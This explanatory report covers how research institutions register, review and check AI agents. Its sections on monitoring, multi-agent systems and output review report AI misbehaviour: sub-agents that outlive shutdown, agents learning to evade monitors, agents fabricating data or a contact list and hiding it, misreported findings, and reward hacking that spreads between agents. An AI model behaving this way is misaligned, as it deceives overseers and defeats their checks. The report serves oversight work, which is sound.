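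The IRS audit is the most useful because GAO had access to the internal inventory and looked for uses missing from it. As of June 2025, the inventory listed 126 active uses but omitted several tools that help criminal investigators gather information online. The investigators said that federal rules on commercial tools had been unclear, and that listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven tools. GAO suggests a brief description in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed one for sensitive uses. This arrangement would also suit laboratories with confidential projects.

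The dates in the inventory allow a rough estimate of how incomplete it used to be. In August 2022 the IRS reported 10 uses of AI. GAO later found 43 others that had begun before then but entered the internal inventory only in 2023 or later. If all of them belonged on the first list, that list was about 19% complete (10 of 53). Some probably did not belong, because the definition of AI has changed and agencies may withhold research and sensitive uses from public lists, but any uses still unreported would make the figure lower. One tool, which looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, took more than two and a half years to appear.

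Any institution can make the same calculation if each entry records when the agent started and when somebody registered it. The result can only show how complete the register was in the past.

About half of the IRS entries (62) had at least one fault. More than a quarter omitted the benefit the agency expected. After losing staff, the AI team had suspended its reviews of entries and accepted some with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. The officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. They were right for the purpose of finding agents, because somebody can ask the contact for the rest.

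The public inventory is also a poor substitute for the internal one. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 uses, while its internal inventory listed 107. NASA published 18 uses in 2024, and its internal list could likewise have been much longer.

### The Dutch comparison

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using, were testing or had stopped using, then looked for those systems in the government's public algorithm register. The organisations named 433 systems, and only 22 of them (5%) were in the register, according to the court's full report in Dutch, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024).

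The 5% figure makes the register look less complete than it was, because not every system had to be registered and the 433 included 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations no longer used. Only 120 were known to be in use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register would have covered only 18% of them.

The court's count of 433 systems is a minimum, which also makes the register look more complete than it was. The court relied on what the organisations reported and did not check whether their answers were complete. It also left out AI that civil servants used on their own initiative, which is where many unregistered agents would be.

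The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) warns that organisations have an incentive to put their systems in the lowest risk class, because they classify the systems themselves and a higher class brings more requirements. For the same reason, a university that counted only agents that their owners classed as high-risk could report 100% completeness while missing several dangerous ones.

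By July 2025 the register had grown to 1,000 algorithms, not all of them AI. But more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered none, and the country's data protection authority called for registration to become compulsory for government bodies (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, 2025).

### Surveys by security companies

Security vendors have published alarming figures about agents in business. Delinea, which sells account and access management software, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports that employees were bypassing approval for AI tools, and that 42% of the leaders said many agents' credentials stayed active until an audit. The leaders all worked at organisations with at least 500 employees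 that were already using or piloting AI, and the other employees all used AI for work, so the results don't describe workplaces in general.

A smaller survey by Salt Security, which also sells security products, covered just over 380 professionals. According to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), 49.8% confirmed or suspected that an agent had done something unintended or unauthorised in the past year, although the article's headline says that half of companies confirmed such actions. Only 12.5% could consistently trace everything that all their agents had done.

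Both sponsors benefit if readers worry about agents, and neither survey singled out research institutions. More importantly, neither counted unregistered agents. Whether an agent is registered can't be inferred from how well a company tracks it or how it behaves. These surveys, like the one in which 82% of organisations had found an unapproved agent, suggest that the problem is common but can't show what share of agents a typical register misses.

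### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate the number of agents in an institution. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If the second batch includes half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish. For agents, the register serves as the first catch and a search as the second.

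Suppose a university has 120 agents on its register. A scan of accounts and devices finds 90 agents, 60 of which are on the register. The scan has therefore found half of the registered agents. If it also found half of all agents, the university has 180 in total.

The Chapman formula makes a small correction that matters when the numbers are low. With n1 agents on the first list, n2 on the second and m on both, the estimated total is:

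(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (121 × 91)/61 − 1 ≈ 180

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is the square root of

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

or about 9.3 agents. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 161 to 198. The register is therefore about two thirds complete, with a range of about 61% to 74%.

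The university now knows of 150 different agents, 120 from the register and another 30 from the scan. If the owners of those 30 register them, completeness rises to about 83%. Neither method found the remaining 30 or so, and the university can't use the formula to locate them.

### When the estimate is wrong

The calculation depends on four assumptions, and a university is likely to break all of them to some extent.

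1. The set of agents stays the same while the university makes both lists. If the register dates from January and the scan from June, many agents will have started or stopped in between.
2. Staff can tell when the two lists refer to the same agent. If they overlook ten matches because the names differ, m falls from 60 to 50 and the estimate jumps to 215. The federal inventory has this problem, since some agencies don't give their uses permanent identifiers, and Brookings had to match them by agency and name.
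3. Everything on both lists is an agent in scope. If 15 of the scan's unregistered finds are really chatbots, the estimate drops to 150 and the register looks 80% complete.
4. Being on the register makes an agent neither more nor less likely to turn up in the scan.

The fourth assumption causes the most trouble. Scans cover laboratories with managed computers, and the IT office also reminds those laboratories about the register. Both may miss a postdoc who runs an agent on her own laptop under her own login.

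Suppose the university has another 60 agents of this kind, so that the real total is 240. Neither list includes any of them, so n1, n2 and m are still 120, 90 and 60, and the formula still gives 180, but the register is only 50% complete. The confidence interval allows only for chance and ends at 198, well below the real total. If the two methods had been independent across all 240 agents, the lists would have had about 45 agents in common (120 × 90/240), so the actual overlap of 60 makes them look more thorough than they are.

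The estimate will also be too low, though by less, if some agents are just harder than others for both methods to find. It will be too high if most registered agents run on the cluster and the scan covers mainly laptops, because the overlap will be too small. But agents that are hard to find in one way are often hard to find in others, so a university should usually treat the estimated total as a minimum and the estimated completeness as a maximum.

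A second list helps if it misses different agents from the first. Bills from model suppliers, for example, include agents on private laptops if the university pays for the model. With three lists, a statistician can also test whether some of them tend to find the same agents. The university can also check a scan by starting ten harmless test agents without telling the people who run the scan. If they find only three, the scan is weak, at least for agents like those.

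The most direct check is to visit a few randomly chosen laboratories and go through what is running with the people who work there. Suppose the university has 60 laboratories, and visits to 12 of them find 48 agents, of which 24 are registered. That suggests the register is 50% complete, well below the two thirds from the formula. The gap suggests that some agents are missing from both the register and the scan. The figure is rough because 12 laboratories are a small sample. It also depends on people mentioning the agents on their own laptops, which they are more likely to do if the university promises that anyone who discloses an agent during a visit can register it without penalty.

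## Reviewing how agents work

A register entry describes an agent as it was when somebody last edited the entry. A workflow review checks whether the description is still true and whether the institution still wants the agent to do the work described. The review ends with a decision to renew, restrict or retire the agent.

### One review from start to finish

The genomics agent's entry expires on January 31, 2027. Suppose a reviewer from the research computing office begins the next review on January 11, four months after the last one. The agent has run about 300 times in those four months, and she has three hours for the review.

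| Step | Who does it | Minutes | What goes into the review note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm owner and purpose | Reviewer and owner | 15 | Whether the owner and deputy are still in post; the purpose in the owner's words |
| Compare permissions | Account staff export them; reviewer compares | 30 | Each difference from the entry, and who approved or removed it |
| Read run records | Reviewer | 75 | Which runs she read, how she chose them, anything unexpected |
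| Check model and prompt | Reviewer, then whoever made the change | 20 | Versions in use and the reason for each change |
| Test the stop | Cluster operator; reviewer watches | 20 | Time taken; anything still running afterwards |
| Renew, restrict or retire | Reviewer proposes; head of her office signs | 20 | Decision, reasons, new expiry date |

The reviewer asks Helen Marsh, the agent's owner, what the agent is for before showing her its register entry. If Marsh has to ask the postdoc for the answer, she is probably the wrong owner.

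The list of permissions has to come from the account system, because Marsh knows only which permissions she requested. The list shows that in November the cluster staff added the agent's account to a group that can read a folder of human tumour samples. The agent has never opened the folder, but the reviewer has the access removed because the register entry lists no human ethics approval.

She then reads ten run records, five chosen at random and five chosen because the runs were unusually long or included a refused command. During one run, at two in the morning, the agent asked whether to exclude a sample, got no reply for twenty minutes and excluded it. The expected behaviour in the agent's register entry is "asks before excluding a sample", so strictly speaking the agent complied.

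The reason appears in the next step. The entry lists system prompt 6, but the runs since October used prompt 7. The postdoc had added a line to prompt 7 telling the agent not to wait long for replies, and nobody had told Marsh about the change.

For the stop test, the operator starts a harmless run with all three sub-agents, suspends the account, cancels its jobs and checks whether anything is still running. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that sub-agents can keep running unseen after the agent that started them is terminated. They recommend a shutdown command that passes down to every sub-agent, with time limits and caps on the number of sub-agents in case the command fails. Stanford University requires a test of the kill switch when an agent goes into service but does not list a repeat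 test among the later duties. An agent that has gained sub-agents since its first test may no longer stop in the same way.

The reviewer proposes renewing the agent for six months on two conditions: a run must stop if nobody answers the agent's question, and Marsh must approve changes to the prompt. If the three projects had ended, the reviewer would have proposed retiring the agent. Marsh can dispute the findings, but she can't renew her own agent. The reviewer also states in the note that she left about 290 of the runs unread.

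### Calendar reviews and triggered reviews

Stanford University divides an agent's life into six stages: planning, building, pre-launch review, launch, operation and retirement. The checks during operation depend on the category of agent. An individual agent gets a periodic check of the controls that stop sensitive data from leaking. An internal workflow agent also gets continuous logging, software that detects drift, and a quarterly access review. An external-facing agent gets all of these, plus continuous monitoring with alerts and regular checks of output quality and bias.

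Individual agents at Stanford have no scheduled access review. Each uses one person's account, so Stanford treats the possible damage as limited to that person. But some people's accounts give access to many systems, and a genomics agent running under a postdoc's login could go for years without anyone else checking it.

An agent goes through the pre-launch review again on scheduled dates and after any of eight kinds of change. The examples and the last column below are not part of the framework.

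| Change | Example for the genomics agent | Could software notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to more data | Human tumour samples | Yes |
| New tools or write permissions | Permission to send email | Yes |
| Wider audience | A second laboratory starts using it | Partly, from logins |
| Material change of model or system prompt | Prompt 7 replaces prompt 6 | Yes, but not whether it is material |
| New jurisdiction or regulation | Work for a hospital abroad | No |
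| Incident that reveals an unknown risk | The exclusion of sample 7 | Only once someone reports it |
| System comes into scope | Patient data reach an agent that was exempt | Not if nobody registered it |
| New use case | Doctors choose treatments from its gene lists | No |

Triggers are much faster than scheduled reviews for changes that software can detect. If somebody gives the agent access to tumour samples on a random day, an annual review will detect the change six months later on average, and a quarterly review about six weeks later. A nightly comparison of the agent's account with its register entry would detect it by the next morning.

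The other changes are discovered only if somebody reports them, usually the person whose work will stop while the agent is reclassified. The rule about systems that come into scope is probably the weakest. While the genomics agent handles only mouse data, it is likely to be outside Stanford University's framework and so has no record there. When the tumour samples arrive, the laboratory may be the only party that knows about them.

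Scheduled reviews can catch changes that triggered reviews miss. A postdoc may make fifteen edits to a prompt, none of them material on its own. A project can end, or an owner can leave, and neither event is on Stanford's list of triggers. An institution needs both scheduled and triggered reviews, with software handling as many of the triggers as it can.

How small a change should trigger a review is harder to settle. The University of Minnesota reviews a supplier's system whenever the product changes, particularly for new model versions, or the university's use of it changes significantly. Stanford University's rule covers a switch to a different foundation model, but it is unclear whether a move from version 3.2 to 3.3 would count. The version that swapped sample labels in the earlier example was a small update of this kind, which favours Minnesota's rule. To limit the work, one office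 could test each new version for everybody, and owners could then rerun one old analysis whose answer they know.

### What monitoring leaves out

Monitoring software compares an agent's actions with rules that somebody has written. It would have raised no alerts in the January example, because the cluster staff were entitled to change the group, the agent never opened the folder, and the postdoc was allowed to edit the prompt. A programmer could write an alert for each of these events now that they have happened. Reviews are one way to discover which alerts are missing.

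Someone also has to check the monitoring. METR's finding that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered some training runs came from people who looked for gaps.

AI monitors can read far more run records than a person can and may well take over most of the reading. But they can't tell from a log whether Marsh still wants the work done. Reid and colleagues add that a developer who trains agents on a monitor's scores may end up teaching the agents to evade the monitor.

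Reviews cannot replace monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face began within days of the evaluations restarting, when the next quarterly review could have been months away.

### How independent the reviewer is

Professional codes for auditors treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades it from 0 to 3 on three scales and takes the lowest grade as the overall result. The scales cover who controls the reviewer, how much technology the reviewer's AI tools share with the agent (the "substrate"), and who could have altered the evidence without being caught.

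| Grade | Who controls the reviewer | Technology shared with the agent | Who could still alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version; some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | An outside body that the organisation pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | The provider, before the record is sealed |
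| 3 | An outside body that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI model, or fixed checks that anyone can rerun | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The middle scale matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent misses a fault with probability p, an AI reviewer misses it with the same probability, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is

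p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model misses 10% of faults (p = 10%), both miss 1% when their errors are unrelated and 10% when their errors always coincide, in which case the second model adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the correlation between errors, ρ, at about 0.44, based on a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was only about as informative as two independent judges. At that value both models miss about 5% of faults, so even a reviewing model from another vendor catches only about half of what the agent missed. This estimate is rough because the judges were scoring text, not auditing agents.

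The January review would probably get grade 1. The research computing office is a separate team in the same university, and whoever runs the central log server could alter the records. The reviewer read the ten records herself, so her review did not rely on the agent's model. If she had instead relied on a summary of all 300 runs by an assistant built on that model, the grade might have fallen to 0.

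Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest at least grade 1 on every scale for low-risk systems and grade 2 for high-risk ones, which would mean hiring an outside reviewer for every high-tier agent. Their own calculations suggest that an internal team with different technology would be a cheaper place to start. In their model, such a team with the strongest evidence finds and reports 51.6% of missed faults of the hardest kind, while an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family and has slightly weaker evidence reports 8.9%. The internal team fails the high-risk minimum, however, because it belongs to the same organisation.

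These percentages depend on values the two researchers chose, and the model leaves out anything human reviewers find on their own, but the ranking is still plausible. A university with a limited budget should probably buy a different reviewing model and tamper-evident logs first, and bring in outsiders for an annual audit of its high-tier agents.

The paper's protocol has seven steps. The first is an inventory of agents, tools and credentials, and a good register would supply most of it. If a vendor won't disclose which model its reviewing tool uses, the protocol caps the technology grade at 1. A named person with the authority to withhold approval must sign the result. Each important record should also state what it covers, because a signed and unaltered record can still be incomplete. One company applied the protocol to its own records of web pages and found 74 readings that stopped exactly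 at its software's size limit.

### Agents that work together

Suppose the sequencing facility's transfer agent starts adding a "T" to the names of files from mouse tumours, and the genomics agent reads "T" as "treated". Both agents act within their permissions, and each could pass the review described above even though the resulting gene lists would be wrong.

Handovers of this kind are a common weak point. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. They recommend that agents pass information in fixed, named fields instead of free text. A field called "tissue type" would have prevented the confusion if both owners had used the same definitions.

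They also describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A reviewer who looked at any one agent would mostly have seen it searching through files it was allowed to open.

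Linked agents need a joint review, starting with a map of what each agent passes to the others. Reid and colleagues suggest a way to test whether such a review works. The institution picks some completed workflows and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, what evidence the agents used, and where someone could have intervened. It records how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they take, which handovers the reviewers miss, and how confident the reviewers are.

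To score the answers, one person with plenty of time could first work out what happened to a particular gene list. A second reviewer would then get an hour with the same logs. If she can explain the statistics but not where the "T" came from, either the logs or her tools are inadequate. Her confidence also matters, because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong account is unlikely to ask for help.

A reconstruction can fail because the record has gaps or because the decisive step is hard to find in a complete record. Better logs and search tools help with both problems. Reid and colleagues also describe harm with no decisive step, caused by several actions that were each reasonable. The "T" is arguably such a case. The institution should decide beforehand who is responsible for the whole chain of actions, or the two owners may each blame the other's agent.

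Joint review gets harder when a chain crosses into another institution. The university can't read a collaborator's logs or stop its agent unless the collaborator has agreed, so the agreement that grants data access should cover both.

### What a year of reviews costs

Suppose a university has 180 registered agents. The figures below are illustrative and count only the reviewers' time.

| Tier | Agents | Hours per review | Reviews a year | Total hours |
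|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 | 0.25 | 1 | 30 |
| Moderate | 45 | 3 | 1 | 135 |
| High | 15 | 8 | 4 | 480 |
| All | 180 | | | 645 |

This is about 40% of one full-time job, at 1,600 working hours a year. The 15 high-tier agents, 8% of the total, take up 74% of the time.

The total depends mainly on how the university in this example reviews its 15 high-tier agents. Stanford University's quarterly review covers only access. If the example university gave each high-tier agent one full review a year and three two-hour access reviews, the high tier would need 210 hours instead of 480, and the total would fall to 375 hours. If it kept all four reviews full and assigned two reviewers to each, the total would rise to 1,125 hours.

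Classification affects the review workload nearly as much. Moving an agent from the moderate tier to the high tier adds 29 hours a year, so moving 15 of them brings the total to 1,080 hours. This gives the review office a reason to accept an owner's claim that an agent is only moderately risky, so somebody outside the office should check a few of these decisions.

Other assumptions make less difference. Two triggered reviews a year for each of the 60 moderate- and high-tier agents, at an hour per review, would add 120 hours. Spending an hour on each low-tier agent instead of 15 minutes would add 90 hours. A university with ten times as many agents (1,800) in the same proportions would need about four full-time reviewers, which is a serious expense, though perhaps a modest one for an institution running that many agents.

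### When review becomes a formality

The hours recorded on a timesheet don't show how carefully someone reviewed an agent's work. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong quarter after quarter, and who annoys a colleague whenever she objects, has a strong incentive to start approving the work without checking it carefully.

The closest evidence comes from access reviews, in which managers periodically confirm which permissions their staff still need. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten experts what percentage of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations were excessive. The average guess was 22.8%, but in a case study cited in the paper, reviewers revoked 1.2%.

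These figures come from different places, and two of the four researchers work for a company that sells access-management software. But even if the experts' guess was five times too high for the organisation in the case study, its reviewers would have left about three quarters of the excessive permissions in place.

The same reasons would apply to agents. Managers often don't know what a permission with a cryptic name is for, and reviewing permissions isn't their main job. Revoking a permission that somebody needs interrupts work immediately, while confirming an unnecessary one usually has no visible effect. More frequent reviews may not help. According to Baumer and colleagues, some organisations run quarterly reviews where a yearly one would do, because they expect some reviews to fail for lack of participation.

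In an experiment described in the same paper, 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, reviewed permissions in a fictitious marketing department. The software preselected "accept" for some, "reject" for others, and nothing for the rest. The defaults significantly changed how people revoked permissions, and the method also saved time and reduced frustration. But Baumer and colleagues conclude that improving decisions overall would require more advanced methods. A university that preselected "reject" might revoke more permissions, but not necessarily the right ones.

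*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) is about people who approve agent-drafted policies for shared data, and it proposes changes to their workload. If an honest person approves drafts without reading them, an attacker who can write the drafts can in effect publish. The paper recommends showing approvers only what has changed, sending flagged changes to two people, and capping how many flagged changes each person may handle in a given period. The rest wait in a queue whose length is public, so that a shortage of reviewers causes a visible backlog instead of careless approvals.

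Marsh's reviewer would then start from two differences, the group and the prompt, instead of an entry with 18 fields. But an error in the original entry would never show up as a change. *Subjects, Not Authors* partly addresses this by requiring a full check the first time, and an occasional full review later would also help.

An institution can also test its reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known faults and measuring how many the reviewers catch, how long they spend on each case, and how often they overrule the system. The university could give five of its 45 moderate-tier agents permission to read an empty folder they don't need. If the reviewers notice only one of the five, the reviews are largely a formality.

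The results of ordinary reviews are informative too. If one agent in ten has a permission it doesn't need, there is less than a 1% chance that 45 careful reviews would all find nothing, so a year without findings should worry the head of the office.

### Low-tier agents

US ethics committees used to have a similar problem with low-risk research. The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects, required them to review each ongoing study at least once a year. A revision published in 2017, and in general effect since January 2019, dropped this requirement for most minimal-risk studies and for riskier ones in which only data analysis remains. One stated aim was to reduce burden and delay for researchers. A committee can still require a yearly review of a low-risk study, but it has to record why. Researchers must still get approval before they change a study and report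 unexpected problems promptly.

For these studies, the regulators dropped yearly reviews but kept the reviews triggered by specific events. They were judging where committees should spend their time, which doesn't prove that the yearly reviews had protected nobody. The comparison with agents is also imperfect, because a survey study usually changes only when the researcher changes it, whereas an agent's supplier can change the model overnight. Low-tier agents can do without an annual review only if software compares their permissions and versions with their register entries, and each agent stops on its expiry date unless its owner renews it.

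Dropping the 15-minute reviews would save only 30 hours, or 5% of the total, so a better reason to drop them is that the office could spend the time on full reviews. In 36 hours, it could give 12 randomly chosen low-tier agents the full three-hour review, and every owner would know that their own agent might be chosen next.

The random reviews would also check whether owners had assigned the right tiers. If three of the 12 agents belonged in a higher tier, the best estimate would be that about 30 of the 120 do, though a sample of 12 leaves a wide margin of error.

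Institutions should keep the yearly review for some low-tier agents and record the reason, as the ethics committees do. The clearest case is agents that keep a memory between runs, because the software comparison would miss changes in their behaviour.

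## Checking the results agents produce

An agent can stay within its permissions, follow its approved prompt, stop when told to, and still produce a wrong list of genes. A workflow review would not catch this error. Checking the list requires an output review, usually by someone who knows the science.

### Correctness, method and reproducibility

An output review can check whether a result is correct, whether the agent obtained it properly, and whether other people could reproduce it. A result can pass any two of these checks and fail the third.

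*Correctness* concerns the result itself. If the genomics agent swaps the treated and untreated groups, it will report that a gene became twice as active when its activity halved. A colleague can catch this by working out one gene by hand. Mistakes of interpretation are harder to catch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests agents on tasks from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent counted these failures correctly but wrongly presented them as a key finding about the models' abilities.

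A check of *method* looks for improper ways of getting a good result:

- Data leakage: the agent trains a program to tell tumours from healthy tissue, and tissue from the same mouse is in both the training data and the test data. The program may score well only because it recognises the mouse.
- Selective reporting: the agent tests twenty genes that the treatment doesn't affect. At the usual 5% threshold, and if the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gene will seem to respond. A report on that gene alone would mislead readers even if every number in it were accurate.
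- A gamed metric: somebody tells the agent to get as many samples as possible through quality control, and it lowers the pass mark.

*Reproducibility* means that another person can get the same result from the recorded data, code and settings. If the agent downloads the latest gene names from a website that changes a month later, a rerun might give 205 genes instead of 212, even though the original list may have been right. The list that left out sample 7 would reproduce, because the code would leave the sample out every time. Reproducibility is therefore weak evidence that a result is true, but it makes the other checks much easier.

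### What a machine can check, and what needs an expert

Software can check a result if somebody can state beforehand exactly what would make it right.

| Result | Software can check that | An expert has to judge whether |
|---|---|---|
| List of genes | A rerun gives the same list and uses all twelve samples | The agent had a good reason to exclude a sample |
| Literature summary | Each cited paper exists and contains the quotation | The summary is fair and omits nothing important |
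| Program that detects tumours | No mouse is in both the training and test data | The test mice resemble the cases that matter |
| Mathematical proof | Every step follows | The formal statement matches the original problem |

Mathematics has gone furthest with machine checking. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between elementary particles. OpenAI had not yet released the written proof, which is 1,147 pages long. A proof checker saves people from verifying the steps by hand, but it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so an expert still has to read the statement.

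In data analysis, software can usually score an agent's answer only if somebody already knows the correct one. *EpiBench*, a benchmark from the software vendor LatchBio, divides real workflows in epigenomics (the study of chemical changes that affect how genes work) into 106 tasks with answers that software can score. In some tasks, the files support a different answer from the one common in the literature, so an agent that relies on the literature fails. A laboratory could build a similar set of tasks from its own past analyses to check whether an agent can still do familiar work, but this would not show whether the agent's newest result is right.

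Machine-scored tests can also miss differences that experts see. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch graded the work of six models by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

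An earlier round in October had 11 tasks in five areas, including research design and graphic design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much context as a new employee and had one attempt, with no human help. That is a hard test, and it doesn't show how well an agent would do if a colleague sent its work back for revision. Epoch is also a single organisation grading the kind of work it does itself. But Hong and colleagues note that an output scoring 65% is still a failed task, because a person has to find and fix each mistake. They also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so fewer kinds of work now need an expert.

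Expert grading is slow and partly subjective. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an in-depth evaluation that covered just two papers. The researchers acknowledge that such work leaves them a lot of freedom in design and interpretation, and that they are known for a particular position on AI progress. They would like to include "adversarial collaborators" in the core team in future. A university could similarly choose a reviewer who doubts an important result to check it.

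### Faults that don't show in the paper

Most scientific review starts from a finished paper, where faults of method are hard to find. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from an idea to a written paper. The researchers invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that neither system could have seen the data before.

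Researchers tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for data leakage by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A method that hadn't used the test data should then score no more than about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would indicate a problem. Neither system had looked at the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own in five of its 20 runs, and it reported 100% accuracy in three of those. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two of 20 runs. Its papers didn't disclose this, and neither did some of The AI Scientist v2's.

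To test for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues took five experiments ranked from best to worst and reversed their scores on the test data, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. A sound selection process ignores test scores, so its choices should not have changed. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, but afterwards it chose that experiment 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory the share rose from 1% to 10%.

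Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the two faults above as well as badly chosen benchmarks and misused metrics. For each of the four kinds of fault, it judged 200 projects, half of them faulty. Some faults were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them.

| What the auditor saw | Faulty projects it flagged | Sound projects it flagged | Correct verdicts |
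|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

When given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. For data leakage, it flagged sound projects more often than faulty ones (56% against 47%). Access to the logs and code helped most with this problem, raising correct verdicts from 45.5% to 80%.

The systems and the auditor used models that are now more than a year old, and current models may well do better. But no model can detect an omitted experiment from a paper that contains no sign of it. An output review should therefore start from the run records and the code.

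Even 74% is less useful than it seems when most results are sound. Suppose the auditor checks the genomics agent's 900 runs from one year, and 45 of them (5%) are faulty. At the rates in the table, it would flag 35 faulty runs and about 257 sound ones. A person would have to read all 292 to find the 35, and the auditor would miss the other ten.

### The shortcuts reviewers take

Giving people the logs doesn't mean that they will read them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), the researchers interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work. Most were very experienced, but they had adopted four shortcuts for reviewing an agent's output:

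1. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
2. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
3. They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
4. They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. There were exceptions, including a developer who read and approved every line of serious work.

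The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study can't show how common these habits are, and it didn't cover checking scientific results. But a biologist who reviews an agent's statistics is in much the same position as the developer working in an unfamiliar language.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because there is more output than anyone can read. That seems fair for a prototype, but for a published result the reviewer should at least record which shortcuts she took. A note such as "I reran the code and checked three genes by hand" is more useful to the next reader than "reviewed".

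### Cheating that spreads

Trusting passing tests is the riskiest of these habits, because agents can learn to pass a test without doing the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to get past a test, so a perfect score was a sign of cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

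Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

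Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model. The other OpenAI models that Vaid tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases, so the choice of model may matter a great deal. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. It is therefore unclear how often a first cheat arises in a working laboratory, or whether a dubious way of excluding samples would spread in the same way.

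If it does, faulty results will cluster. One team of agents sharing a folder could produce dozens of bad results while every other team produces none. That affects how a university should choose which outputs to check.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose a share p of an institution's outputs are faulty and a reviewer checks n of them, chosen at random from a large number. The chance that none of the n is faulty is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the reviewer needs

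n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With a 5% fault rate, the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 outputs. With a 1% fault rate, it gives 299. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault she sees. If she catches only 60% of them, p becomes 0.6p, and the number of outputs for a 5% fault rate rises from 59 to 99.

| Share of outputs with a fault | Reviewer catches every fault | Reviewer catches 60% of faults |
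|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The last column treats each fault as a separate chance to catch something, which may be too optimistic. A reviewer who doesn't understand how an agent corrects for differences between sequencing machines will miss a mistake in that correction however many outputs she checks. Adding a reviewer with different expertise would then help more than checking a larger sample.

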